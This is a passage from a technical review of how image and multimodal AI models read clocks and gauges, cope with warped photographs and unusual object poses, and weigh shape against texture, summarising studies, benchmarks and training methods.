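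The researchers attribute the habit to a prior in the language model. The versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters have image encoders of the same size, but the 72-billion version gave the answer three times as often as the 7-billion one. The 32-billion version gave it slightly less often than the 7-billion one, so the language model's size alone doesn't explain the habit. The models also favoured round numbers on other instruments, giving far too many readings at multiples of ten.

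Models lose the habit of answering 10:10 more easily than they learn to read the instrument. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,900 synthetic pictures with evenly spread readings. Its share of 10:10 answers on clock photographs fell from 24% to 3%, but its accuracy on all the photographs rose only from 14.6% to 19.7%. Llama 4 Scout never answered 10:10 for a photograph, yet it read only 8% of the dials correctly.

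Image generators have a similar tendency, which Cazzaniga reduced by adding a drawing of a dial to the request. This raised the share of images with all three clocks correct from 34% to 75%. Describing the position of the hands in words worked no better than giving the time in digits. Many of these generators could therefore draw unusual times when they had a picture to follow, but not from a description.

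### Keeping the reading fixed

MeasureBench photographs differ in instrument, reading, camera angle and lighting all at once, so they can't be used to isolate the effect of any one of these. In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a program that draws clocks and half-circle gauges and controls the reading separately from the camera and lighting. They describe each picture by its state and appearance, as in the definition of abstraction given earlier, and require both invariance to appearance and sensitivity to state.

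The test has four conditions: clean pictures that vary only mildly, pictures with a tilted camera, pictures with altered lighting (including glare and blur), and the hardest pictures, which combine the tilt and the altered lighting. Tilting the camera squashes the dial in one direction, much like the stretching described for Dalí's clocks, but doesn't change the reading.

The table compares clean clocks with the hardest condition. A reading counts as exact only if it is right to the minute. The last row shows Qwen3-VL-4B after training with a method Hu and colleagues call TriSCA.

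| Model | Exact, clean | Exact, hardest | Mean absolute error, clean | Mean absolute error, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 20.1% | 16.1% | 32 min | 81 min |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3% | 3.1% | 63 min | 73 min |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5.1% | 2.0% | 54 min | 100 min |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 37.4% | 20.0% | 24 min | 44 min |

Hu and colleagues argue that models are fragile because they depend on appearance. The exact scores are weak evidence for this, because if a model reads only one clean clock in twenty correctly, its accuracy can't fall much. The average errors are more informative. Guessing would give an average error of about 180 minutes. The untrained Qwen model did better than that on clean dials, so it was getting some information from them, but it lost much of that information when the camera and lighting changed. Molmo2 lost even more. Gemini's average error hardly changed,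 which suggests that its main problem was imprecision rather than dependence on appearance.

Molmo2 has 8 billion parameters, but on clean clocks it beat Gemini and a Qwen model with 235 billion. Its predecessor, Molmo, was trained partly on a set of clock pictures made for that purpose. This is some evidence that training on clocks matters more than model size, although the models differ in many other ways.

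### Do pictures with the same reading lie close together?

The researchers also examined the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. It turns each picture into vectors, and pooling these gives one list of numbers per picture. If the encoder organised pictures by the reading they show, two pictures of a clock at 12:00 would have similar lists even under different lighting, and a picture of 12:01 would have a list that was close to theirs but distinguishable.

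Their retrieval measure takes one picture, finds the picture with the most similar list, and checks whether both show the same reading. The readings matched in 77.33% of cases before training and 90.00% after.

The silhouette score uses distances to whole groups of pictures. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be a picture's average distance to the other pictures with the same reading, and $d_{\text{other}}$ its average distance to the closest group with a different reading. The picture's score is

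$$\frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{same}}}{\max(d_{\text{same}},\, d_{\text{other}})}.$$

The score is close to 1 if pictures with the same reading form a tight, separate group, around 0 if the groups overlap, and negative if a picture is closer to another group than to its own. The average score was 0.0725 before training and 0.3409 after, which roughly means that pictures with the same reading were at first 7% closer to one another than to the nearest other group, and later 34% closer.

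The two starting values are compatible because a picture can have one very similar partner while the rest of its group is spread out. A low silhouette score is also less of a problem for clocks than for cats and dogs, because a good map of clock times should place 12:01 right next to 12:00, which lowers the score.

Hu and colleagues say that current models largely ignore how readings relate to one another and rely on superficial appearance. A retrieval rate of 77% doesn't fit that very well, because it suggests that the encoder kept a good deal of information about the time. Yet the whole model gave the exact time for only 5% of clean clocks, so part of the difficulty may come later, when the language model turns the encoder's output into an answer. The comparison is rough, because retrieval is easier when the pictures in the pool show times that are far apart.

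### Three stages of training

TriSCA begins with the image encoder and leaves the language model unchanged. The training data consists of 400,000 synthetic triplets. Each has an anchor picture, a second picture with the same reading but a different appearance, and a third with a different reading. Write $d_+$ for the anchor's distance to the picture with the same reading and $d_-$ for its distance to the other one. The penalty for a triplet is

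$$\max(0,\; d_+ - d_- + m),$$

where $m$ is a margin. Suppose the distances are 3 and 4 and the margin is 2. The penalty is then 1, and training adjusts the encoder to bring the matching pictures together or push the other one away until the difference between the distances reaches 2. The margin grows with the gap between the readings, so the encoder has to separate 12:00 from 6:00 more widely than from 12:01. At the same time, the model practises giving the right answer for the anchor picture.

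In the next stage, the model learns to write out its steps. The drawing program sets the position of every pointer, so it could be used to produce 200,000 examples with worked answers. Each answer identifies the pointer, estimates its position on the dial, converts that position to the scale and gives the reading. Training now also adjusts the language model.

The last stage uses 1,273 real photographs and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to the same photograph and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer that is off by $d$ earns a reward of

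$$e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the tolerance. An exact answer earns 1, one that is off by $\sigma$ earns 0.61, and one that is off by $3\sigma$ earns almost nothing. There is also a small reward for using the right format. The aim is to give some credit for near misses, which ordinary right-or-wrong scoring treats the same as wild guesses.

Hu and colleagues tested different combinations of stages on the hardest clocks. The encoder stage alone raised accuracy from 2.0% to 7.0%, and adding the written steps raised it to 11.0%. Adding the final, reward-based stage raised it to 20.0%, but using that stage alone didn't help (1.8%). They infer that rewards only help once the model has a stable internal picture of the dial. A simpler possibility is that a model can't learn much from rewards if nearly all its attempts are wrong.

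It is less clear that the distance penalty and partial-credit rewards caused the gains. The encoder stage combined the penalty with ordinary training on 400,000 clocks and gauges, and the researchers don't report results for that training alone. The better retrieval and silhouette scores don't settle this, since the penalty trains the encoder to bring matching pictures together. The researchers also don't compare partial-credit rewards with right-or-wrong ones. Lin and colleagues did so with their own training method, and accuracy on photographs was practically the same, at 19.6% and 19.7%.

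Training made the model much better at reading clocks in general, but the evidence that it also became less sensitive to their appearance is mixed. On the hardest clocks, it kept 53% of the accuracy it had on clean clocks, up from 39% before training. However, its average error grew by 85% from clean clocks to the hardest ones, just as it had before training.

### From synthetic dials to real photographs

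The trained model has only 4 billion parameters, but its accuracy on the real dials in MeasureBench rose from 12.0% to 28.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 31.5%. On the synthetic dials, its accuracy rose much less, from 10.1% to 13.1%. A model that had learned to read dials of any style should have improved substantially on both.

The real photographs in the last training stage may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues collected them online, and Lin and colleagues found some of theirs through Google's image search, so some pictures could be in both sets. The researchers don't report checking for overlap. Even without it, the training photographs probably resembled the real test pictures more than they resembled the synthetic ones.

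The new skill didn't carry over to other instruments either. Accuracy on photographs of straight scales fell from 11.9% to 10.4%, although reading a ruler also involves judging a position between two marks. Hu and colleagues present this as a sign that the training is well targeted and does little harm elsewhere. It also means the model had not learned a general way to read scales.

A model's training method can matter as much as its training pictures. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same synthetic pictures in different ways. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 10.9% to 35.2% on synthetic pictures and from 14.6% to 19.7% on photographs. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers raised accuracy on synthetic pictures almost as much, to 29.7%, but lowered it on photographs to 12.5%. These results suggest that another training method might have helped Fu and colleagues'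 models, which also improved on familiar clocks but not on photographs.

### What a higher score can show

GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.7% on ClockBench is good evidence that it can read clocks it has never seen, because the test clocks are private and a model could not score that high by repeating a favourite answer. But keeping the test private only keeps those particular images out of the training data. Illingworth points out that anyone can generate unlimited labelled clock faces, and thinks this is why models improved so quickly once a benchmark existed. A company could easily train on Roman numerals and mirrored dials without outsiders knowing. ClockBench would then mostly measure how many clock styles the company had thought to include, which is useful to know but is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new style.

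OpenAI's jump from 15% to 50.6% between two versions of GPT-5 could have come from a deliberate effort on clocks or from a better image encoder. Tests on other instruments could help show which, because a better encoder should also improve readings of rulers and pressure gauges. Hu and colleagues' results for straight scales suggest that extra training on clocks might not.

Results for each design would also help. A score of 66.7% means that a model read 120 of the 180 clocks correctly. It could do that by reading all five clocks in 24 designs and none in the other 12, which would mean that it can tell the time but only on certain faces. It could also misread about a third of the clocks regardless of design, which would mean that its problem is precision and the style of the face hardly matters. If a design counted only when a model read all five of its clocks correctly, the first model would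 score 24 out of 36 and the second would score about 5, assuming that its mistakes fell at random.

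## Warped photographs and objects in unusual poses

A clock reading depends on exact angles, so even a mild bend can mislead a model that measures them. Naming an object requires much less precision, since a dog is still a dog in a slightly warped photograph or in one taken from above. A small warp moves every part of the object a little and leaves them all in view, whereas a new viewpoint can hide some parts and completely change the object's outline. Networks trained on ordinary photographs became quite tolerant of small warps but had much more trouble with new viewpoints.

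### How far a small warp moves the output

Describe a greyscale picture by a function $x(s)$ that gives the brightness at each point $s$. A deformation assigns every point a displacement $\tau(s)$, an arrow with a length and a direction. The warped picture, written $\tau x$, is

$$[\tau x](s) = x(s - \tau(s)),$$

so the brightness now at $s$ is the brightness that used to be at $s - \tau(s)$. If every arrow points three pixels to the right, the whole picture shifts by three pixels. If the arrows change gradually from one point to the next, the picture bulges and sags like a print on a rubber sheet. The stretched clock dials are a simple case, in which the arrows get longer towards the left and right edges.

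Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured how networks respond to random diffeomorphisms, which are smooth warps with smooth inverses, so they neither tear nor fold the picture. The researchers built each warp by adding waves of random height, kept the picture's edges fixed, and set the strength so that a typical point moved by about one pixel.

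Let $f(x)$ be the list of numbers a network outputs for picture $x$. The relative stability is

$$R_f = \frac{\langle \|f(\tau x) - f(x)\|^2 \rangle}{\langle \|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|^2 \rangle}.$$

The top of the fraction is the squared distance the output moves when the picture is warped. The bottom is the squared distance it moves when random noise $\eta$ is added to the pixels, with the noise scaled to change the pixel values by as much as a typical warp does. The angle brackets here mean the median over many pictures and many warps or noise patterns. Despite the name, a low $R_f$ means the network is more stable.

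Here is an example with invented numbers. Before training, a warp and noise each move a network's output by a squared distance of 4, so $R_f$ is 1. After training, the warp moves the output by 6 and the noise by 150, so $R_f$ is 0.04. The warp moves the output further than before training, but the network has become far less sensitive to warps than to noise.

Petrini and colleagues trained 15 network designs on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and found that the share of test pictures a network got wrong was roughly

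$$0.2\sqrt{R_f}.$$

For the invented network, this gives an error rate of 4%. A network with half that error would have a quarter of the $R_f$. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between error and $R_f$ was 0.97. Untrained networks had an $R_f$ of about 1, so their design alone gave them no special tolerance of warps. Training lowered $R_f$ to between 0.01 and 0.1 in most modern convolutional networks. A simple network without convolutions had an $R_f$ above 1 after training, which means that warps changed its output more than noise did.

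The numerator alone predicts accuracy much less well. Better networks reacted more strongly to small changes in general, including noise, and Petrini and colleagues think this is because a good network has to change its output sharply at the border between two categories. Dividing by the effect of noise adjusts for this greater sensitivity. But $R_f$ is still not a full test of abstraction, because slight warping and a little noise both leave the right answer the same, and the measure includes no change that alters it.

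A low $R_f$ may also be a by-product of learning rather than the reason a network does well. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) created artificial data in which each category is made of large parts, which are made of smaller parts, with blank space between them. Moving a part slightly within its blank space doesn't change the category. Networks needed the same number of training examples to learn to ignore these movements as to learn how the parts fit together. If photographs work the same way, tolerance of warps is a sign that a network has found the parts.

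A one-pixel shift is only about 3% of the width of a CIFAR10 picture, so these results are weak evidence of how models handle a melted watch. Larger warps can help a model. In *Constructive Distortion*, Dalal, Vashishtha and colleagues (2025) recorded which parts of a picture a multimodal model drew on most when answering a question. They then widened the rows and columns containing those parts, squeezed the others, and gave the same model the warped picture. Accuracy rose for four models across nine benchmarks, with no further training. The benefit of enlarging small details evidently outweighed any harm from the distortion. However, these warps kept horizontal and vertical lines straight, and most questions of this kind don't depend on exact proportions.

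### Buses turned upside down

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer graphics to show familiar objects from every side. They kept the 30 most realistic of about 100 detailed 3D models, all from ImageNet categories found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google, named 83% of ordinary views of these objects correctly, so their artificial look was not a serious obstacle. The researchers then rendered each object at random angles, positions and distances against a plain background. For the median object, the network was right in only 3.09% of these images.

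That figure exaggerates the effect of turning an object. Most of the random distances were greater than any used for the ordinary views, and most of the network's correct answers were for objects close to the camera, so many of the failures must have involved objects that looked small in the image. Alcorn and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the images people could recognise.

Another of their tests isolates rotation better, because it started from poses in which the network had identified the object correctly and changed one setting at a time. Turning the object to a random new angle caused an error in 69% to 83% of cases, depending on the axis, and the smallest turn that caused one was typically 8 to 10 degrees. The starting poses were also random, so some were probably already close to causing an error. Inception-v3 did far better on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same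 from every side.

The researchers also trained AlexNet, an older network, on unusual poses of the 30 objects together with the ordinary ImageNet pictures. Its error rate on random poses fell from 99.7% to 6.7% for those objects, but only from 99.8% to 89.2% for seven other objects from the same categories. As with the clocks, training helped mostly with what it covered. But the extra training included only one 3D model per category, so AlexNet had little chance to learn what different upside-down buses have in common.

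### ObjectNet

Real photographs produced a smaller but still very large drop. For *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), nearly 6,000 paid workers photographed objects in their own homes. An animated box on each worker's phone showed how to turn the object, and the instructions specified one of four rooms and one of three camera angles. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs. These covered 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

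On the shared categories, six networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. Newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap hardly narrowed. In a preliminary check, seven people identified the objects in about 95% of the photographs.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the three things they varied. Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by 20 points for rotation, 15 for camera angle and 15 for room. This breakdown is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers ranked the conditions from best to worst separately for each category before averaging, which produces a gap even if the conditions make no difference. A typical category had about 160 photographs, or 40 per room. ResNet-152 was right 29% of the time, and at that accuracy chance alone would put the best and worst of four rooms about 15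 points apart. The overall drop doesn't depend on this ranking, but the share due to rotation remains uncertain.

*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) raises another objection, that some of the drop could come from the objects' surroundings. ImageNet networks learned mainly from pictures of single objects, while an ObjectNet photograph may show several things in a room. The paper proposes testing the networks on the objects alone. Barbu and colleagues had noted that most of their objects were near the centre and clearly visible, which should limit this problem but doesn't remove it.

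Extra training on ObjectNet helped less than usual. On 11 other collections, eight training pictures per category typically raised accuracy by about 37 points. On ObjectNet, eight per category raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 per category raised it only to 50%. Because the researchers retrained only the last layer, the smaller gains suggest that the earlier layers didn't produce features that stayed useful across such varied photographs.

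### Larger training sets

In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023), Abbas and Deny tested 38 later networks on 17 rendered objects. Unusual poses lowered accuracy by 29.5 points on average. The best network, trained on 300 million pictures, lost only 14.5 points. Large training sets generally helped more than any particular design.

That network's training had included rotated copies of flat pictures. It performed very well when a whole image was rotated, but less well when the object was turned in depth. It is easy to make a new training example by rotating a flat picture, but showing the back of a bus requires another photograph or a 3D model.

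Turns of 90 degrees caused the most errors. For turns in depth, this may be because a long object turned by 90 degrees can point straight at the camera and look short, while an object turned by 180 degrees, seen from far enough away, has the mirror image of its original outline.

Unusual poses are also rare in everyday pictures. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on videos made by people walking around real objects, which would show the back of a chair, for example, but not its underside. Average accuracy was only 5.2 points lower than on a comparable set of ordinary photographs.

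Some widely used image encoders still have trouble with rotation in the image plane. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports a test in which a simple classifier used the output of the encoder DINOv2 to label the kind of object in each part of a photograph. Turning the photograph by 90 degrees reduced the overlap with the correct regions from 0.76 to 0.46, but shifting it made no difference. The classifier had learned from upright photographs, so the encoder may have kept the relevant information in a form the classifier couldn't use.

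### People and models on the same images

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) directly compared people and networks on the same unusual poses, which none of the studies above did. It used 51 objects, including a cannon, a canoe and a backpack. The researchers made 180 random rotations of each object and ran them through the network EfficientNet. For the test, they chose 51 upright images, 51 rotated images that EfficientNet classified correctly and 45 that it misclassified. The objects had no background, so only the pose could explain a difference in results between upright and rotated images.

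Each question offered two names, one of them correct, so guessing would give a score of 50%. The wrong name was one that EfficientNet had ranked highly, and for the 45 images the network had got wrong, it was usually the network's answer. Twenty-four people took the test. Half saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Flickering coloured squares then appeared for half a second to interrupt further processing. Everyone then answered the same questions again with no time limit, taking two seconds on average.

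| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
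| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The five vision networks included convolutional networks and vision transformers, and one was trained on 3.6 billion pictures. The best of them scored only 70.1% on unusual poses. Google's two Gemini models did nearly as well as people who had no time limit. The other models in the table scored between these two levels or lower. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, but the researchers counted any reply other than the two names as wrong, so it may have rejected both names on some images.

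Choosing images that had fooled EfficientNet put other networks at a disadvantage. The five networks scored 54% on those images and 80% on the rotated images that EfficientNet had named correctly. People scored almost 100% on the latter, so the selection explains only part of the gap between people and the networks.

Ollikka and colleagues could not establish why Gemini did so well. Unlike the vision networks, it received the two names with the picture, so it could check each one against the image. But GPT-4o had the same advantage and did much worse. Gemini may have learned from more pictures of rotated objects. It may also have seen these particular objects, because the 3D models came from a public website.

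### What people lose in a brief look

With 150 milliseconds to look, people named upright objects as accurately as they did with no limit, but their accuracy on unusual poses fell by about 10 points. With 40 milliseconds, accuracy fell by 8 points on upright objects and 29 on unusual poses. Ollikka and colleagues infer that recognising an object in an unusual pose takes extra mental processing, which the flickering squares interrupt. This explanation fits older work, cited by Abbas and Deny, showing that the time people need to recognise a tilted object grows steadily with the angle.

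The brain may use the extra time to collect more evidence from a noisy signal. Later visual areas may also send information back to earlier ones, which seems to begin after about 80 milliseconds. People may also move their eyes across the object or draw on other parts of the brain, but these processes probably start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds.

The experiment doesn't show that any of this processing is specific to rotation, because it included no upright images that were equally difficult. An upright object in fog might also take longer to recognise. The experiment also doesn't show that a program needs extra time, since Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7% when the researchers asked it for an answer of one or two words, with no written reasoning first.

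At 40 milliseconds, people scored about as well as the vision networks on unusual poses, which might suggest that a brief look works much like a single pass through a network. To check, the researchers measured whether people and networks made mistakes on the same images. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of images on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected by chance given their scores. The error consistency is

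$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two viewers are each right on 70% of the images. By chance, both would be right on 49% and both wrong on 9%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 58%. If they actually match on 79%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

Networks were significantly more consistent with one another than with people. Choosing images by whether EfficientNet got them wrong probably increased this difference, since other networks tended to misclassify the same images. In one example, all five networks labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people got it right after 40 milliseconds. In another, the networks correctly identified a jellyfish, while most people chose "lampshade", which fits its overall shape. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's structure and networks more on its details,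 but note that testing this would require changing structure and details separately.

### Learning from several views

Most image models learn from unrelated photographs, which rarely show the same object from several sides. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested models that learn from sets of pictures of the same place. The most successful, VGGT, receives pictures taken from several positions and learns to predict where each camera was and how far away each visible point is. It also estimates how reliable each distance prediction is.

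The test showed three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and the task was to pick the odd one out. Some objects were familiar, like chairs, and others were abstract shapes that nobody could have seen before. VGGT had no training on this task, so the researchers gave it the images in pairs and used its confidence estimates. If two images show the same object, the model can match points between them and its confidence should be high. The researchers therefore took the image whose pairs had the lowest confidence as the model's choice.

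On a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and more than 300 human participants scored 78.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. DINOv2, which learned from single images, scored 28.5%. Bonnen and colleagues conclude that learning from several views is enough to produce human-level 3D perception, but three other multi-view models fell short of human accuracy.

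The comparison with DINOv2 is also less direct than it seems, because VGGT uses DINOv2 as its encoder. VGGT could not have done so well if the encoder's output had contained too little information about 3D shape. The researchers scored DINOv2 by how similar its outputs were for each pair of images, which may have missed much of that information. Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*. They tested several vision transformers, including DINOv2, on whether two images showed the same object after a rotation, and found that the middle layers gave better results than the last one.

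Bonnen and colleagues also compared VGGT's layers with how long people took to answer. They recorded the layer at which the model's right answer emerged and then stayed the same through all later layers. When it emerged late, people also took longer, by up to a second. The researchers acknowledge that this may only mean that the same images are hard for both people and the model.

VGGT's success shows that a network can learn to relate very different views without any built-in rules of geometry. It doesn't show that VGGT could identify an upside-down fire engine, because matching two views is a different task from naming an object. A person can see that two pictures show the same strange lump without knowing what it is.

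### Newer multimodal models

Nobody seems to have published results for newer multimodal models on Ollikka and colleagues' 147 images, so it is unclear how many now match Gemini's score. Recent studies have tested related skills instead. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) uses 615 pairs of pictures showing a scene from two viewpoints, with one object altered so that it no longer fits the change of view. People and models try to pick that object from up to 26 labelled ones, and the models do badly. The task is harder than naming a rotated object because the model has to work out how everything in the scene should look from the new position.

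*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 multimodal models on rotation. On average, the models correctly judged whether an object had turned between two pictures 87.8% of the time, and the strongest were almost perfect. They were much worse at estimating the angle and tended to give a few standard values, much as models reading gauges tended to give round numbers. When the question asked only for a rough angle, a simple classifier working from a model's internal numbers was substantially more accurate than the model's own answers, so part of the problem lay in how the models used what they had encoded. For finer angles, the internal numbers contained less information about the rotation.

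## Images whose shape and texture disagree

A network could recognize a cat in an ordinary photograph by its outline or its fur, so a correct answer doesn't show which it used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated the two with a cue-conflict test, in which each picture combines the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always classified the pictures by shape, while the convolutional networks of the time mostly used texture. The finding became a standard account of how networks differ from people, but later experiments have made it much less certain.

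### A cat with elephant skin

The test uses 16 categories: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six other objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). For each category, the researchers collected ten photographs of single objects on white backgrounds and three texture pictures. The elephant texture is a patch of skin, but bottles have no distinctive surface, so their texture is a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only pictures that four convolutional networks all classified correctly.

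They combined the pictures by style transfer, which uses the filter responses of a trained network. The responses at each position describe the layout of the object photograph. To describe a texture, the method ignores position and records how strongly each pair of filters responds together:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p),$$

where $F_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $p$. Because the sum runs over the whole picture, it captures which small patterns occur together but not where they are. A program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its layout roughly matches the cat's and its sums roughly match those of the elephant skin.

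The researchers made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. In 80 of these, the two categories are the same, so they are not scored.

### The shape-bias score

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks chose among the same categories. Let $n_s$ be the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The shape bias is

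$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Suppose a network's answer matches the shape in 180 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture in 620 and neither in the other 400. Its shape bias is 180 divided by 800, or 22.5%, because the score leaves out the 400 answers that match neither.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and between 17% and 43% for three other networks.

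These scores measure a preference rather than correctness. Geirhos and colleagues told people that there was no right or wrong answer, and under the definition of abstraction given earlier, "cat" is correct only if the question is about the outline. People also can't switch their preference off completely. When the researchers asked another group to ignore the shapes and name the textures, its shape bias was still about 70%, according to Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*

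### Training on restyled images

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the preference for texture came from the networks' design or from their training pictures by making a second version of ImageNet. They repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which mostly preserved the larger shapes but stopped texture from predicting the category. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Because the same design could favour shape, the training pictures are the more likely cause of the preference for texture.

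Another of their experiments suggests why training on ordinary ImageNet pictures encourages networks to use texture. A network restricted to windows of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When the researchers trained and tested it on the repainted pictures, the figure was only 10%. Small patches of surface are often enough to classify an ordinary photograph, so a network can rely on texture instead of learning the object's overall shape.

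The network trained on repainted pictures also handled most kinds of distortion better, including noise and low contrast, although it had never seen them in training. It did worse on blurred pictures. But a higher shape bias doesn't show that a network has learned to use an object's global shape, meaning the overall arrangement of its parts. Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, cite earlier evidence that networks trained on restyled images still seem unable to use global shape.

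Their own experiments show that a network can learn to classify images without using shape, even when it is able to learn shape. In one of their training sets, horizontal rectangles were red or blue and vertical ones were green or magenta, so either orientation or colour gave the right answer. ResNet-50 and three other standard networks learned the colours. These networks performed at chance on grey rectangles and were almost always wrong when the researchers swapped the colours. Yet small convolutional networks, most of which had also relied on colour, learned the orientations almost perfectly when all the training rectangles were grey.

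Jarvers and Neumann trace this preference to the training process. Adjusting a network to improve its answer for one picture also changes its answers for others. When a network relies on colour or texture, the other pictures affected tend to belong to the same category as the first, so the adjustments reinforce one another. They found no such pattern in networks that relied on shape.

### Can a prompt change the preference?

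Later image models rely more on shape. Gavrikov and colleagues cite work showing that vision transformers have a higher shape bias than convolutional networks, and that training them on pictures paired with text, as in CLIP, raises it further. The only models they knew of with a human level of shape bias were image generators used as classifiers, which choose the label that best accounts for the picture.

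On the cue-conflict test, multimodal models that chose from a list of categories had shape biases from 52.9% to 73.8%. Most scored higher than CLIP, the image encoder many of them used, which scored about 60%. The models tested, such as GPT-4V, dated from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The encoders' output contained information about both cues, but the language models usually assigned nearly all the probability to one answer. For LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most likely answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the choice between shape and texture depends largely on the language model, so the wording of the prompt might influence it.

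Prompts had some effect. Different wordings moved the shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, between 49% and 72%, with little change in how often it named one of the two cues. Asking for texture generally had more effect than asking for shape, perhaps because the models already favoured shape. Like people, the models could only partly follow the instruction.

Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on seven other conflicts. Prompts worked almost perfectly for some of these conflicts. For example, when a word covered a photograph of something else, a prompt could make models name the word at least 98% of the time.

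In the test most similar to shape versus texture, each image combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. Prompts could raise the preference for either cue to only 48–68%. When the researchers added 32 trained vectors to the image encoder's input and left the rest of the model unchanged, the preference rose to 87–99% in the two models they tried. The models must therefore have already had much of the information needed, but written instructions couldn't make them use it. Larger models were easier to steer with prompts on average, although the 2024 study had found no sign of this for shape and texture.

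### When the score rises for the wrong reason

Shape bias is a relative score. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises ten times as many shapes.

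A network's shape bias can also rise without any improvement in recognising shapes. A network that labels 20% of pictures by shape and 60% by texture has a shape bias of 25%. If damage to the network reduces the texture figure to 20%, its shape bias doubles to 50%.

Kim and colleagues reduced the precision of the weights in ResNet networks in steps, from 32 bits per number down to 2. The networks became less accurate on ordinary photographs, but their shape bias increased. When the researchers tested shape and texture recognition separately, they found that the networks had become worse at both.

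Another problem with these pictures is that people recognise the shapes more easily than the textures. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name one cue at a time and measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet labels, they named the shape in only 4% of the pictures and the texture in only 21% on average, so most of their answers don't count towards the score.

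Kim and colleagues' replacement test has ten categories that people can recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they can recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Each picture contains only one cue. A model's score on each picture is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right label, so ranking it second earns half a point. Shape and texture have separate average scores. Texture made up 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict pictures.

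This is a better measure of what a network can recognise, but it no longer shows which cue the network follows when shape and texture disagree. The balance between shape and texture also depends on the categories, since hourglasses may be easier or harder to recognise than strawberries.

### Adding shading and shadows

An outline filled with a flat texture lacks the shading that normally helps to show an object's depth. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the effect of this omission in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. They used 3D computer models of 100 objects in ten categories, including elephants, mugs and phones, and rendered each object from 12 angles with 100 different textures, which gave 120,000 images. One version kept the shading and the shadows that parts of an object cast on each other, and the other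 kept only the textured outline.

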